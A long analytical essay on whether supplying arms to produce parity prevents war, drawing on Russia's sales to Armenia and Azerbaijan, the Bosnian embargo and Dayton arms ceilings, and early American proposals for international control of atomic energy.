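SIPRI, the Stockholm institute whose arms registers Kinsella and Tillema used, estimates that Russia supplied 94 percent of Armenia's imports of major arms in 2011–20 and 60 percent of Azerbaijan's. Azerbaijan's total imports were 8.2 times as large as Armenia's, so Russia supplied Azerbaijan with about five times as much as it supplied Armenia. The table converts the percentages into volumes, with Armenia's total imports set at 1.

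| Supplier, 2011–20 | Volume to Armenia | Volume to Azerbaijan |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 0.94 | 4.92 |
| Israel | – | 2.21 |
| Belarus | – | 0.58 |
| Turkey | – | 0.24 |
| Others | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Total | 1.00 | 8.20 |

Russia therefore delivered about five times as much weaponry to Azerbaijan as to Armenia. These volumes are meant to reflect the weapons' military value rather than the price paid, so Armenia's discounts don't explain the gap.

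Azerbaijan's other arms suppliers also contributed to the imbalance. If Russia had sold Azerbaijan nothing and the others had sold the same amounts, Azerbaijan would still have imported 3.3 times as much as Armenia. For Armenia's imports to match Azerbaijan's actual total, Russia would have had to supply Armenia with almost nine times as much as it did.

The import ratio probably overstates Azerbaijan's military advantage. It omits everything the two armies owned before 2011, including the S-300 air defense systems that Armenia got in 2009–10, and it doesn't reflect the mountains that Armenian troops were defending.

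Most of the imbalance began with money, since Azerbaijan has oil and Armenia doesn't. By SIPRI's figures, Azerbaijan spent $2,238 million on its military in 2020 and Armenia spent $634 million, although these were similar shares of GDP, at 5.4 and 4.9 percent. Armenia would have needed to spend about 17 percent of its GDP to match Azerbaijan.

Russian discounts were supposed to make up for Azerbaijan's greater spending on arms. In Panorama.am's *Military imbalance in NK conflict zone not beneficial to Russia* (2017), Armenia's defense minister says his country could buy at Russia's domestic prices through the Collective Security Treaty Organization (CSTO), the Russian-led alliance. But the gap in spending was too large. Daly (2016), in *Russia Proclaims 'Parity' in Arms Sales to Armenia and Azerbaijan*, reports that Azerbaijan bought about $4 billion of Russian weapons between 2010 and 2014,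 while Armenia received a $200 million Russian loan for arms in February 2016. Armenia would have needed a 95 percent discount for that loan to buy as much as Azerbaijan had bought. It also received other Russian aid, some of it free, but evidently not enough to make up the difference.

The compensation also came late. The loan was partly for TOS-1A and Smerch heavy rocket launchers, which Azerbaijan already had. Azerbaijan still protested. According to *Russian Media Leaks Sensitive Details of Armenia's Defense Posture*, it demanded a guarantee that Armenia wouldn't deploy the new weapons in Karabakh or near the border, which would have made them nearly useless.

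Azerbaijan also bought arms from suppliers that Russia didn't control. Israel provided 27 percent of Azerbaijan's major arms over the decade and 69 percent in 2016–20. Its deliveries included reconnaissance drones and loitering munitions, small unmanned aircraft that circle over an area and then dive into a target. EVN Report counts 230 loitering munitions delivered between 2015 and 2019. Turkey's share was only 2.9 percent, but it included at least five armed Bayraktar TB2 drones, which arrived shortly before the 2020 war and became the war's most famous weapon. A supplier counting tanks and artillery could easily have missed how much these purchases mattered.

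### Missile for missile

In 2016 Russia gave Armenia Iskander ballistic missiles, whose 300-kilometer range could reach deep into Azerbaijan. They were the most powerful missiles Armenia had ever owned. *Armenia and Azerbaijan Flex Military Muscles While Nagorno-Karabakh Peace Negotiations Stall* notes that Armenia could hardly have afforded them and that the loan agreement didn't include them. It suggests that Armenia put them on display partly to deter Azerbaijan and partly to answer Armenians who felt that Russia had betrayed them.

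This weapon had the best chance of restoring the balance, because Armenia didn't need as many tanks as Azerbaijan if it could threaten Azerbaijan's cities and oil industry.

Armenia's advantage didn't last. Israel had already delivered a Barak-8 air defense system to Azerbaijan in 2016, and in 2018 it added LORA missiles with a range of 430 kilometers. EVN Report lists four launchers on each side, with 25 Iskander missiles for Armenia and 50 LORA missiles for Azerbaijan. Belarus, Armenia's formal ally in the CSTO, also sold Azerbaijan ten Polonez rocket systems with a range of 200 kilometers. In the 2020 war, Armenia reportedly fired one Iskander deep into Azerbaijan, and by unconfirmed accounts the Barak-8 shot one down. Azerbaijan reportedly used at least one LORA against a bridge.

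Armenia's other prestige purchase, four Su-30SM fighters that Russia delivered in 2019 for $120 million, seems to have played no part in the war. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan admitted afterward that the jets had come without missiles.

Outsiders tracking the military balance had incomplete records. SIPRI found that Russia left the Iskanders out of its reports to the United Nations arms register, and that Israel left out all its major arms exports to Azerbaijan. These gaps added to the private information that Fearon considers a cause of war.

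### Four days, then six weeks

On the night of 2 April 2016, the worst fighting since 1994 broke out along the line between the two armies, and it lasted until Russia helped arrange a truce on 5 April. AP counted about 75 soldiers dead in the first week, and Armenia later acknowledged losing 92 servicemen, according to *An Unfrozen Karabakh Threatens to Ignite Entire Region*. Armenian forces also lost some ground. Armenia said Azerbaijan used its Russian rocket launchers, the kind that Armenia had just arranged to buy. Critics in Azatutyun's *Russia Defends Arms Sales To Azerbaijan* (2016) said the Russian contracts had emboldened Azerbaijan to attack.

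Daly, writing a week after the truce, was cynical about Russia's motives but thought the matching purchases might finally lead the two sides to negotiate seriously. Daly reasoned that Armenia's new anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles would probably cancel Azerbaijan's advantage, leaving neither army able to win outright.

Russia did shift its sales somewhat. In Armenpress' *Russia will not continue supplying weapons to Azerbaijan with the same scale*, the Russian senator Konstantin Kosachev says Russia would fulfill its existing contracts but not keep selling at the old rate. According to EVN Report, Russia's share of Azerbaijan's arms imports fell from 80 percent in 2009–13 to 31 percent in 2015–19, while Israel's rose to 60 percent. So Medvedev was at least partly right that Azerbaijan could buy weapons elsewhere.

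The front line was relatively calm in 2018 and 2019. Clashes on the border between the two countries killed at least 16 people in July 2020, and full-scale war began on 27 September. Davis reports that Azerbaijan is widely believed to have planned and started it. Turkey gave Azerbaijan support that Russia, Armenia's supplier, did not match. It backed Azerbaijan politically in the open and, according to EVN Report, probably provided the crews for the Bayraktar drones. Satellite images also showed Turkish F-16s at Azerbaijani airbases during the war.

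Three ceasefires failed in October before a fourth held. By then Azerbaijan had retaken about a third of Nagorno-Karabakh and most of the surrounding districts, and was threatening to take the rest. Armenia agreed to give up the remaining districts, and 1,960 Russian peacekeepers moved in to protect what was left of the Armenian-held region. SIPRI estimates that about 5,700 people died. Davis cites about 6,700 from a different dataset and mentions a count of more than 7,100.

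Russian weapons killed people on both sides. SIPRI describes reports of Azerbaijan losing Russian-made armored vehicles to Russian-made anti-tank missiles. Any restraint from depending on one supplier would have applied mainly to Armenia, the side that wanted to keep things as they were.

### From the 2023 takeover to a draft constitution

In September 2023 Azerbaijan seized the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh in a rapid offensive while the Russian peacekeepers were still there. Nearly all of the region's Armenians fled to Armenia, and Pashinyan accused Azerbaijan of ethnic cleansing.

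Organski thought a much stronger state needn't fight to get what it wants. Azerbaijan was by then much stronger and fought anyway, if only briefly. In Powell's model, it would have fought because its share of the territory was still smaller than its share of the power. The takeover closed that gap, which may help explain why a peace agreement became possible so soon afterwards. But the people who lost their homes would have little reason to call the result stability.

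In August 2025 the two governments signed a peace declaration with American backing. They also initialed a treaty but haven't signed it. Azerbaijan objects to Armenia's constitution, whose preamble refers to a Soviet-era call for unification with Nagorno-Karabakh (Papachristou, 2026, *Armenia proposes new constitution in step towards peace with Azerbaijan*). This objection seems to fit Powell's observation that the stronger side asks for more as its advantage grows.

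Pashinyan won another term in June 2026, in an election that many saw as a vote on the peace process. Azadlıq Radiosu's *Paşinyan vaxt qazanmaq üçün referendumu indiki hakimiyyət müddətinin sonuna saxlayacaq* reports that Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, was warning of a "fragile peace" in October, while Pashinyan had talked of settling the matter by 2031. On 23 November Armenia published a draft constitution without the disputed reference. Pashinyan needs at least six opposition legislators to call a referendum on it, but the main opposition parties have rejected the draft. He has promised to resign if voters reject it too. Meanwhile, the two countries are rebuilding trade links and describe their relations as "real peace".

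Armenia has also largely stopped relying on Russia. It froze its CSTO membership in early 2024 and signed a partnership charter with the United States in January 2025, according to Clingendael's *Walking the Geopolitical Tightrope* (2025). RCDS's *Diversifying Armenia's Defense* dates the search for new weapons suppliers to Azerbaijan's attacks of September 2022. Russia's share of Armenia's arms imports had fallen to about 10 percent by 2024. Horizon Weekly's *Armenia signed over $1.5 bln in defense contracts with India* attributes the drop largely to Russia's trouble delivering weapons during its war in Ukraine. Armenia's security council secretary, quoted by Newdosh, said Russia had decided not to deliver them.

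India has become Armenia's largest arms supplier, with 43 percent of its arms imports in 2022–24, according to Report.az's *India accounts for 43% of Armenia's arms imports* (2025). India's rival, Pakistan, has long backed Azerbaijan. By August 2026, ARKA's *New stage in Armenia-India defense partnership* was citing Indian estimates of nearly $2 billion in contracts. France has sold Armenia radars, air defense missiles and artillery worth about $250 million.

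Armenia's rearmament may be shrinking Azerbaijan's military lead, but it seems unlikely to give Azerbaijan a strong motive for preventive war yet. Armenia's Indian contracts, signed over several years, total less than Azerbaijan's military budget for 2020 alone. A signed treaty and a new constitution would also give Azerbaijan less reason to fear what Armenia might do with the weapons.

### Was parity ever tested?

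A defender of parity can argue that this history is not evidence against it, because Armenia and Azerbaijan were never at parity in the years before the war. SIPRI's conclusions give this some support, since its researchers think Azerbaijan's growing superiority may have made it readier to choose force over diplomacy. The calm of 2018 and 2019 also came just after Armenia received its Iskanders and Smerch launchers. But Azerbaijan was receiving LORA missiles and loitering munitions in those same years, so it may simply have been preparing for war.

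This defense is right about parity as a condition, but it doesn't justify selling to both sides to produce parity. That policy failed here in fairly favorable circumstances. Russia was the largest supplier to both rivals, had a military alliance with Armenia, the weaker one, and had good reason to avoid a war. It also gave Armenia better prices. Both countries could buy, but Azerbaijan could afford much more, and Russia wanted the revenue. British ministers had noticed the same problem in 1952, when Egypt could pay for jets and Israel couldn't.

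Arming both sides may instead have made the war possible and deadlier. According to SIPRI, access to more weapons, including new types such as drones, appears to have at least partly driven the escalation. Neither country has much of an arms industry, so Azerbaijan could hardly have mounted the 2020 offensive without imports.

It is less clear that the second war was deadlier. The first war killed some 30,000 people in about six years, or roughly 14 a day. The second killed about a fifth as many in six weeks, or about 130 a day. These averages overstate the difference in intensity, because the heaviest fighting of the first war came in its last years. The second war looks more like Trager's case of a large offensive advantage, where the war is short and fewer people die in total, than like the long and destructive wars he feared most.

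If Russia had armed neither side and other suppliers' sales had stayed the same, Azerbaijan would have imported 3.28 units to Armenia's 0.06, a ratio of about 55 to one. Russian restraint would have helped only if the other suppliers had joined in. In 1992 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe asked its members not to supply forces fighting in Karabakh, but the embargo was voluntary and members disagreed about what it covered. Germany stopped all arms exports to both countries, while Russia, a member and an official mediator, became the main supplier to both. Israel isn't a member, and EVN Report describes how Czech-made rocket launchers reached Azerbaijan through Slovakia and Israel despite the embargo.

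Both readings may be wrong to assume that the weapons made the difference. Azerbaijan had lost a large territory and never accepted the loss, so it might have tried to recover the land under any balance of arms. The bargaining model from earlier makes this objection quite strong. Suppose the disputed land is worth 1, Armenia holds all of it, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. At exact parity, war is worth 0.4 to Azerbaijan and peace is worth nothing. Azerbaijan prefers to fight unless its chance of winning is below 10 percent, so only overwhelming Armenian superiority keeps the peace. Parity could deter Azerbaijan only if it expected to lose at least half the land's value by fighting. Iskander missiles might have inflicted losses that large if Armenia had had more of them and Azerbaijan had not had Israeli air defenses.

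Azerbaijan's claim was just as unresolved in 1995 as in 2020, yet the country waited 26 years to launch a full-scale war. A decade of lopsided arms imports, along with Turkey's support, probably explains the timing. The weapons gave Azerbaijan a good chance of winning a war it already had a reason to fight. Negotiators had those 26 years to arrange a return of territory like Egypt's recovery of Sinai, and each arms delivery strengthened Azerbaijan's position in the talks. Armenian leaders could have offered territory while their army was still strong, but they would have needed to believe that the balance was moving against them, and Russia kept assuring them that it wasn't.

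## Bosnia: arming the weaker side and setting ceilings

The embargo on forces fighting in Karabakh was voluntary, and Russia armed both sides anyway. The UN Security Council imposed a stricter one on Yugoslavia in 1991, banning arms sales to every part of the country as it broke apart. The ban treated all sides alike, but one side already had most of the weapons. After the Bosnian war, the peacemakers instead built up the weaker side and capped heavy weapons on both. Bosnia has had no war since 1995, but tens of thousands of NATO troops were there in the first years, so it is hard to say how much the military balance contributed.

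### An equal ban on unequal armies

Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, built a huge arsenal after his break with Moscow in 1948, in case the Soviet Union attacked, and kept much of it in Bosnia. International Crisis Group's *A Peace, or Just a Cease-Fire* (1997) reports that the federal army positioned many of these weapons around Bosnian cities in the winter and spring of 1991–92. The army later handed them to Bosnian Serb units made up largely of its own former personnel.

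Bosnia declared independence in April 1992. About 44 percent of its people were Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims), 31 percent Serbs and 17 percent Croats. The Bosniaks and Croats started the war with no aircraft and almost no heavy weapons. Serb forces easily captured about 70 percent of the country and besieged Sarajevo.

A ban on new deliveries does not reduce existing stocks. If one army has 300 tanks and the other has three, both can obey the ban and the ratio will stay at 100 to one. Equal shipments to both would narrow it. The UN embargo made no adjustment for which side was ahead, as the Western powers had tried to do, however clumsily, when they rationed arms to the Middle East in the 1950s.

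Weapons also got past the embargo. The United States formally observed it but did not try to stop Croatia from letting weapons, including some from Iran, through to Bosnia. Over three years, these supplies and the Bosniaks' and Croats' greater manpower reduced the Serb advantage.

### The argument over lifting the embargo

*The Bosnian Train and Equip Program* (Lamb, Arkin and Scudder, 2014) describes the American debate in detail. Lamb served on the team that later armed the Bosnians, and the study covers the case for arming them much more fully than the case against.

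The simplest argument for lifting the embargo was self-defense. Serb forces were driving out and killing civilians, and the embargo made it harder for the victims to arm themselves. Supporters also expected arms to bring a settlement sooner, because the Serbs had little reason to compromise while they were winning. The bargaining model makes the same prediction. Madeleine Albright, then the American ambassador to the UN, told other senior officials in August 1995 that "our only successes" had come when the Bosnian Serbs faced a credible threat of force.

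In early 1993, President Clinton chose a policy called "lift and strike," which would have lifted the embargo and added limited air strikes. European allies objected so strongly that he effectively dropped it within about a month. They argued that military measures would only make the conflict worse, and they had peacekeepers in Bosnia who could be put at risk. That danger proved real in May 1995, when the Serbs responded to small NATO air strikes by taking 350 UN peacekeepers hostage.

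In a policy review in early 1995, Clinton's advisers warned that withdrawing the UN force and lifting the embargo would commit the United States to arming and training the Bosnians "for an indefinite period". Congress voted that summer to lift the embargo if the UN force left, but Clinton vetoed the bill in August.

Lifting the embargo would also have given the Serbs a reason to attack before the new weapons were ready, the same danger that followed Egypt's Czech arms deal. The Bosniak enclaves under UN protection would have been obvious targets. But keeping the embargo didn't protect them either. In July 1995, Serb forces overran one of these enclaves, Srebrenica, and killed more than 8,000 Bosniak men.

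It also wasn't clear whom the weapons would be used against. Bosniaks and Croats fought side by side in some places and against each other in others. The United States didn't persuade them to stop fighting each other and form a joint Federation until March 1994, and the Federation at first existed mostly on paper.

The balance shifted in the summer of 1995. Croatia's rebuilt army drove Serb forces out of western Croatia and then advanced with Bosnian units into western Bosnia. NATO bombed Serb targets for 11 days from 30 August. The Serbs agreed to talks, and the settlement negotiated at Dayton, Ohio, that November left them with 49 percent of Bosnia.

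This supports the claim that the Serbs would bargain seriously only once they were losing. It is weaker evidence that lifting the embargo in 1993 would have worked, since the Croatian army and NATO aircraft did most of the damage. The Croatian offensive also killed many Serb civilians and drove many others from their homes. A Serb collapse did more to end the war than an even balance of forces, though parity was the plan for keeping the peace afterward.

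### Ceilings in a ratio of 5:2:2

The *Agreement on Regional Stabilization*, the military annex to the Dayton settlement published by the Office of the High Representative, gave the parties 180 days to negotiate limits on tanks, other armored vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. If they failed, Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, could keep 75 percent of its existing holdings, while Croatia and Bosnia could each have holdings equal to 30 percent of Yugoslavia's. The resulting 5:2:2 ratio roughly matched the three populations. Within Bosnia, the Federation would get two weapons for every one allowed to Republika Srpska, the Bosnian Serb entity.

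The parties signed an agreement in Florence in June 1996, and its ceilings match the formula. Yugoslavia's limit of 1,025 tanks implies a starting figure of about 1,367. Thirty percent of that is 410, the limit for Croatia and for Bosnia. Splitting Bosnia's 410 two to one gives 273 for the Federation and 137 for Republika Srpska.

The table compares these limits with outside estimates from the Arms Control Association's *Parties Complete Weapons Reductions Under Balkan Arms Control Accord* and with the verified cuts that the International Crisis Group reports.

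| Party | Tanks in 1995 (estimate) | Ceiling | Tanks eliminated by late 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia | 1,300 | 1,025 | 422 |
| Croatia | 400 | 410 | 0 |
| Federation | 135 | 273 | 0 |
| Republika Srpska | 330 | 137 | 280 |

The estimates for the Serbs were evidently too low. Republika Srpska eliminated 280 tanks and was still at or near its ceiling, so it must have started with around 400.

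Whether these ceilings amount to parity depends on who would join a new war. If the two Bosnian armies fought alone, the Federation could have twice as many tanks as the Bosnian Serbs. If Croatia joined the Federation and Yugoslavia stayed out, that advantage would grow to five to one. If both neighbors joined, the Serbs would have 1,162 tanks to their opponents' 683, an advantage of 1.7 to one. If the Federation split, as Bosniaks and Croats had in 1993, these ratios would be of little use. American officials had faced the same difficulty in the 1950s when they tried to decide how many Arab states Israel should balance.

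The cuts began badly. The rules, borrowed from a treaty between NATO and the Soviet bloc, exempted weapons that a party put in museums or converted to civilian use. Republika Srpska assigned an implausible number of its weapons to museum displays, bulldozing and snow-plowing. Foreign governments threatened that NATO, whose commanders controlled all troop movements and training in Bosnia, would stop permitting them. In the spring of 1997, facing a special audit, the Bosnian Serbs admitted they hadn't declared about 850 weapons.

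By the deadline of 31 October 1997 the parties had eliminated nearly 6,600 heavy weapons, more than 5,700 of them artillery pieces, and carried out 185 inspections. Officials accepted that a few hundred more weapons might still be hidden but doubted that these were in good enough condition to matter.

A more serious criticism is that much of the fighting had involved small arms and light artillery, which the agreement mostly did not limit. It did cover guns and mortars of 75 millimeters and above, a lower threshold than in the treaty the negotiators copied. The ceilings also limited only the number of weapons, so a party could replace old tanks with much better ones and still comply.

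### Arming the Federation

The United States used this freedom to strengthen the Federation. Bosnia's president, Alija Izetbegović, had refused to sign the peace agreement without a promise of American training and equipment. The resulting program, Train and Equip, was meant to enable the Federation within a year to deter a ground attack by the Bosnian Serbs, or to defeat one if they had only modest help from Belgrade.

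To receive the weapons, Bosniaks and Croats had to set up a joint defense ministry and army, and the Bosniaks had to send home foreign Islamist fighters and cut their military ties with Iran. A private American company did the training. The Federation stored its heavy weapons on Bosniak territory and the ammunition on Croat territory, so neither side could easily use the weapons without the other.

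Analysts first estimated that the program would cost $740–860 million. It collected about $400 million in cash, equipment and services, with $109 million from the United States and the rest from eight Muslim-majority countries. Lamb and colleagues list 105 donated tanks. With the estimated 135 it had in 1995, the Federation would have about 240, below its ceiling of 273 but well above Republika Srpska's 137. This is hard to reconcile with the International Crisis Group's statement that the Serbs kept a numerical advantage in most categories.

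European governments thought it reckless to bring in more arms so soon after the war. Charles Boyd, a retired American general, called this the most clearly destabilizing thing the United States was doing in Bosnia. In the spring of 1997, Bosniak media were discussing an "endgame", an offensive to retake Serb-held land once foreign troops had left.

In the bargaining model, this was worrying because Train and Equip was arming the side with more reason to want change. The Serbs held almost half the country but had been about a third of the prewar population, so they had good reason to leave things as they were. Many Bosniaks felt the ceasefire had cheated them of a victory, and hundreds of thousands of displaced people couldn't go home.

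The program's director, James Pardew, replied that the Federation had no air force and couldn't sustain an operation for more than two or three days. Lamb and colleagues conclude that the program produced rough parity without emboldening anyone, since the Federation's commanders realized they would gain no major advantage over the Serbs. War didn't resume, but NATO would have opposed any attack, and one of the program's own staff led the study.

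In late 1997 American officials suggested including the Bosnian Serbs, as a reward for cooperation. Their president, Biljana Plavšić, welcomed the idea and said that "equal treatment" of the two armies could only help keep the peace. Her army's chief of staff was more interested in the equipment than the training. In 2005 Bosnia went further than equal treatment and merged its armies.

### How much credit belongs to NATO?

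NATO sent close to 60,000 troops to Bosnia at the end of 1995 and still had about 32,000 there two years later. The International Crisis Group wrote in December 1997 that it was hard to find anyone there who thought peace would survive if the troops left the following June. An official overseeing the arms cuts told the group that "as long as SFOR [the NATO force] is here, nobody will start a war".

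The US government apparently had similar doubts. Some members of Congress had supported Train and Equip because they expected it to let American troops leave within 12 months. But in mid-December 1997, weeks after the parties finished their cuts, Clinton announced that American troops would stay, saying an international force was still needed, according to GAO's *Bosnia Peace Operation* (1998). If the new military balance had been enough to prevent war, NATO could presumably have kept closer to its original schedule, although its troops were also there to protect returning refugees and support the civilian parts of the settlement.

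NATO's presence dealt with two problems that equal weapons don't solve. It addressed Fearon's commitment problem because a powerful army was now enforcing the agreement. A surprise attack would also have been difficult because foreign troops were watching the bases and approving every exercise. NATO's threat to confine the Serbs to barracks also helped bring them into compliance with the weapons ceilings.

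The troops were probably the main reason the peace held in the early years. The ceilings and Train and Equip may have helped by making it safer to reduce the number of troops, but we can't separate the effects of all these measures because they began within about a year of each other. The peace since 2005 doesn't show whether parity between the two Bosnian armies prevents war, because those armies no longer exist.

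### The agreement today

The Florence agreement has outlasted the circumstances that produced it, with only a short suspension during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. Djokic (2025), in *Subregional Arms Control and Conflict Prevention in the Western Balkans*, reports that the parties have destroyed more than 10,000 weapons, some of them voluntarily, and that they carried out at least 817 inspections of military sites between 1997 and 2023. Each year they inspect about 15 percent of the relevant sites, and the host can't refuse an inspection of a declared site.

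Montenegro joined the agreement in 2007 after leaving its union with Serbia, and the two divided Yugoslavia's limits between them. Serbia's limit is now 948 tanks, Croatia's and Bosnia's are 410 each, and Montenegro's is 77. All four countries are well below their limits, possibly more because of small defense budgets than because of the agreement. Djokic thinks it is very difficult to say how much the agreement has contributed to the peace. Its inspectors trust one another, but politicians pay it little attention and the public has barely heard of it.

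Drones are the most obvious gap in the agreement's limits. Serbia has Chinese armed drones, and Croatia ordered six Turkish Bayraktar TB2s in late 2024. As of January 2025, the four governments hadn't agreed on whether to count them. They could treat armed drones as combat aircraft under the existing limits, but creating a new category would mean renegotiating at the highest political level. The NATO Defense College Foundation also sees a risk in Russia's 2023 withdrawal from the European treaty the agreement is based on.

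The limits also leave out most police equipment. Bosnia's army is united, but its police forces aren't, and the Republika Srpska police and some of those in the Federation have been buying armored vehicles.

### What other civil wars suggest

Research on civil wars elsewhere is less encouraging about sending arms.

In *The build-up of coercive capacities*, Pamp, Rudolph and colleagues studied 137 countries from 1949 to 2013 to find out whether governments that import heavy weapons are more likely to face a new civil conflict, defined as one with at least 25 deaths in a year. To get around the reverse causation described earlier, they used purchases of weapons that don't help much against rebels, such as warships and anti-submarine weapons. A government that buys warships because of a foreign rival tends to buy tanks and aircraft at the same time, to keep its forces balanced. If civil conflict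 becomes more likely after those purchases, fear of rebellion probably isn't the explanation.

They found that a new conflict does become more likely, mainly where the danger was already high. In a country with recent conflict, political instability, poverty and a large excluded population, going from no arms imports to the highest level in the data raises the predicted probability of a new conflict from 59 to 80 percent. In a stable, rich country, it rises from 0.09 to 0.6 percent. The relative increase is larger in the safe country, but the absolute increase is only about half a percentage point.

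Bosnia in 1996 was much closer to the dangerous case, so this finding is a warning about Train and Equip. But the study covers governments arming against possible rebels, whereas Train and Equip armed one of two established armies with NATO troops between them. Pamp and colleagues also caution that weapons bought specifically to deter rebels might not have the same effect as the weapons they could measure.

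Once a war is under way, parity between the two sides may make it deadlier. In *Military Technology and Human Loss in Intrastate Conflict*, Mehrl and Thurner (2020) studied how government imports of heavy weapons and small arms affected battle deaths in civil wars from 1989 to 2011. Imports had no effect on the number of deaths where rebels were weak, but multiplied deaths where rebels had equal or superior strength. Their explanation is that weak rebels hide, so the government's main difficulty is finding them, and more artillery doesn't help with that, whereas strong rebels fight open battles, in which extra weapons kill many more people. The only earlier quantitative study they knew of, by Moore in 2012, linked heavy weapons for rebels to deadlier wars and heavy weapons for governments to longer ones, but they consider its results unreliable.

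Their finding is awkward for those who wanted to lift the embargo, because the Bosnian government was fighting better-armed opponents, the situation in which its arms imports should have raised the death toll. But counts of battle deaths normally leave out massacres of captives like the one at Srebrenica, which supporters of lifting the embargo hoped to prevent. More weapons could have meant more soldiers killed in battle and fewer civilians murdered, and we can't tell from the study how those numbers would have compared.

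Outside support for both sides also seems to make wars longer. *The Dynamics of Competitive Intervention* (Han and Keskin, 2025) used 328 conflict episodes between 1975 and 2017, covering 1,677 conflict-years. It counted every pair of foreign states backing opposite sides with weapons, money, training, intelligence or troops, so three backers for the government and two for the rebels make six pairs. Each additional pair reduced the rate at which wars ended by about 10.5 percent, or by 29 percent if the two backers were themselves international rivals. Three pairs of rivals would cut the rate to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be (0.71³ ≈ 0.36).

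The estimate can't hold for very large numbers of backers. In 2014, 50 states supported the Afghan government and four supported the Taliban, which makes 200 pairs. At 10.5 percent per pair, the war would have had almost no chance of ending. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a long war gives more foreign states time to join.

The Bosnian war fits the general pattern, though. Belgrade supported the Serbs throughout, while Croatia, Iran and others helped their opponents, and the fighting lasted more than three years. It ended within months once Croatia's army and NATO's aircraft had shifted the military balance heavily against the Serbs.

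## The United States and the Soviet Union: offers to share the atom and missile defense

In Bosnia the United States armed one side of a foreign conflict, but American leaders also twice considered sharing a decisive technology with their own main rival, the Soviet Union. The technology was atomic energy in 1945–46 and a planned defense against nuclear missiles in 1983–86. Neither offer led to an agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, with help from spies, and nobody has built the missile shield that President Reagan described.

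A rival that shares a capability gives up its own lead, so the other side has good reason to doubt the offer. By contrast, an outside supplier, like Russia in the Caucasus, can arm both sides without weakening its own position against either.

### Stimson changes his mind

Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, at first wanted to use the bomb as leverage. In a paper he gave President Truman at Potsdam in July 1945, he advised going slowly on any disclosure until the Soviet Union put the freedoms in its constitution into practice. By September he had decided that this wouldn't work. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he argued that the Soviets would resent such a demand so much that an agreement would become less likely.

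He guessed that the Soviets would have a bomb in four to twenty years, but he cared less about the date than about whether they would be willing partners by then. If the United States kept negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", he expected Soviet distrust to grow and a secret arms race to follow.

Stimson proposed that the United States stop making and improving atomic bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. It would also impound its existing bombs if all three countries agreed never to use one without the consent of the other two. They might later exchange the commercial benefits of atomic energy. All three would have accepted the same restraints and held the same veto, but Moscow would have received no bombs, and the Americans would still have known far more. Stimson admitted that he was gambling on Soviet good faith and that the plan might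 help the Soviets get a bomb a little sooner.

Stimson's gamble rested on his belief that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". That is harder to apply to Stalin than to colleagues, with whom it may be good advice. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August, before Stimson wrote his proposal.

Truman's cabinet discussed the idea on 21 September. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* supported Stimson completely, while Navy Secretary James Forrestal compared the idea to trying to buy Hitler's goodwill. Stimson had wanted a direct American approach to Moscow, backed by Britain, because he thought the Soviets wouldn't take a debate among many small nations seriously. In November Truman agreed with the British and Canadian prime ministers to send the matter to the United Nations.

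### Equally close to a bomb

An American board of consultants worked out the most detailed plan. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to take over every dangerous part of the atomic industry, from uranium mines to the plants that could make explosive material. The report is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the two officials who oversaw it.

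No country would have a bomb, and the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world so that none had a marked advantage in building one. A country could still seize the plants on its own soil, but the others would see it happen and could respond by seizing the plants on theirs.

One weakness of this kind of symmetry is that the first country to seize a plant gets a head start. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the American plan, estimated that a country could make a bomb within twelve months of a seizure, or sooner with secret preparation. If one country needed eight months and the others twelve, it would have a four-month monopoly. The plan depends heavily on Baruch's assumption that nobody would start a war with a single bomb.

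*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepts that the American monopoly would end within five to twenty years anyway. Revealing theoretical knowledge might save a rival about a year, or no time at all, because the rival would still need plants and practical experience. The report leaves the order of the steps in the transition to negotiators, because the order might determine whether countries agreed to join but wouldn't affect whether the finished system worked. It also reassures American readers that the bombs and plants would stay in the United States during the transition. If the plan broke down, the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", which can't have reassured Soviet officials.

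### Who goes first?

Baruch presented his version at the UN on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority and added punishments for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of his speech, the United States promises to stop making bombs, dispose of the existing ones and hand over its full know-how, but only after a control system is working and the punishments are in place.

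Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union five days later and reversed the order. Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) summarized his draft treaty in a cable home that evening. Under the treaty, countries would promise never to use or make atomic weapons and would destroy all their stocks within three months, while a committee studied policing and sanctions.

| Proposal | First step | Later steps | Position if the deal collapsed in between |
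|---|---|---|---|
| Stimson | All three countries stop work on bombs, and the US impounds its stock | Other countries join | The US still has its bombs |
| Baruch | Inspection, control of uranium and punishments take effect | The US gives up its bombs and remaining secrets | The US has bombs, and the Soviet Union has opened its mines and laboratories |
| Gromyko | The US destroys its bombs | Countries work out inspection and sanctions | The US has no bombs, and nobody can check on the Soviet program |

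Each government preferred an order of steps that left the other exposed to cheating. Suppose a working agreement is worth 10 to each side, an arms race is worth 0, and going first and being cheated is worth −20. Going first is worthwhile only if the other side is more than two-thirds likely to follow. If each side puts that chance at one half, neither goes first, although both would prefer the agreement.

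Small steps can help. If the victim of cheating on the first exchange would lose only 2, and an honest first exchange meant that the rest would follow, a one-in-six chance that the other side was honest would be enough to justify trying. But a cheat could behave well until a step that mattered. Some steps also can't be divided or undone. The United States couldn't take back a secret it had shared, and after foreign inspectors had put a Soviet plant on a map that American bomber crews might use, the Soviet Union couldn't hide it again.

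Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the Soviet plan was a propaganda move. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, he called it disingenuous and said it obscured the basic issue, inspection. Gromyko said in August that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, a newspaper report from the time.

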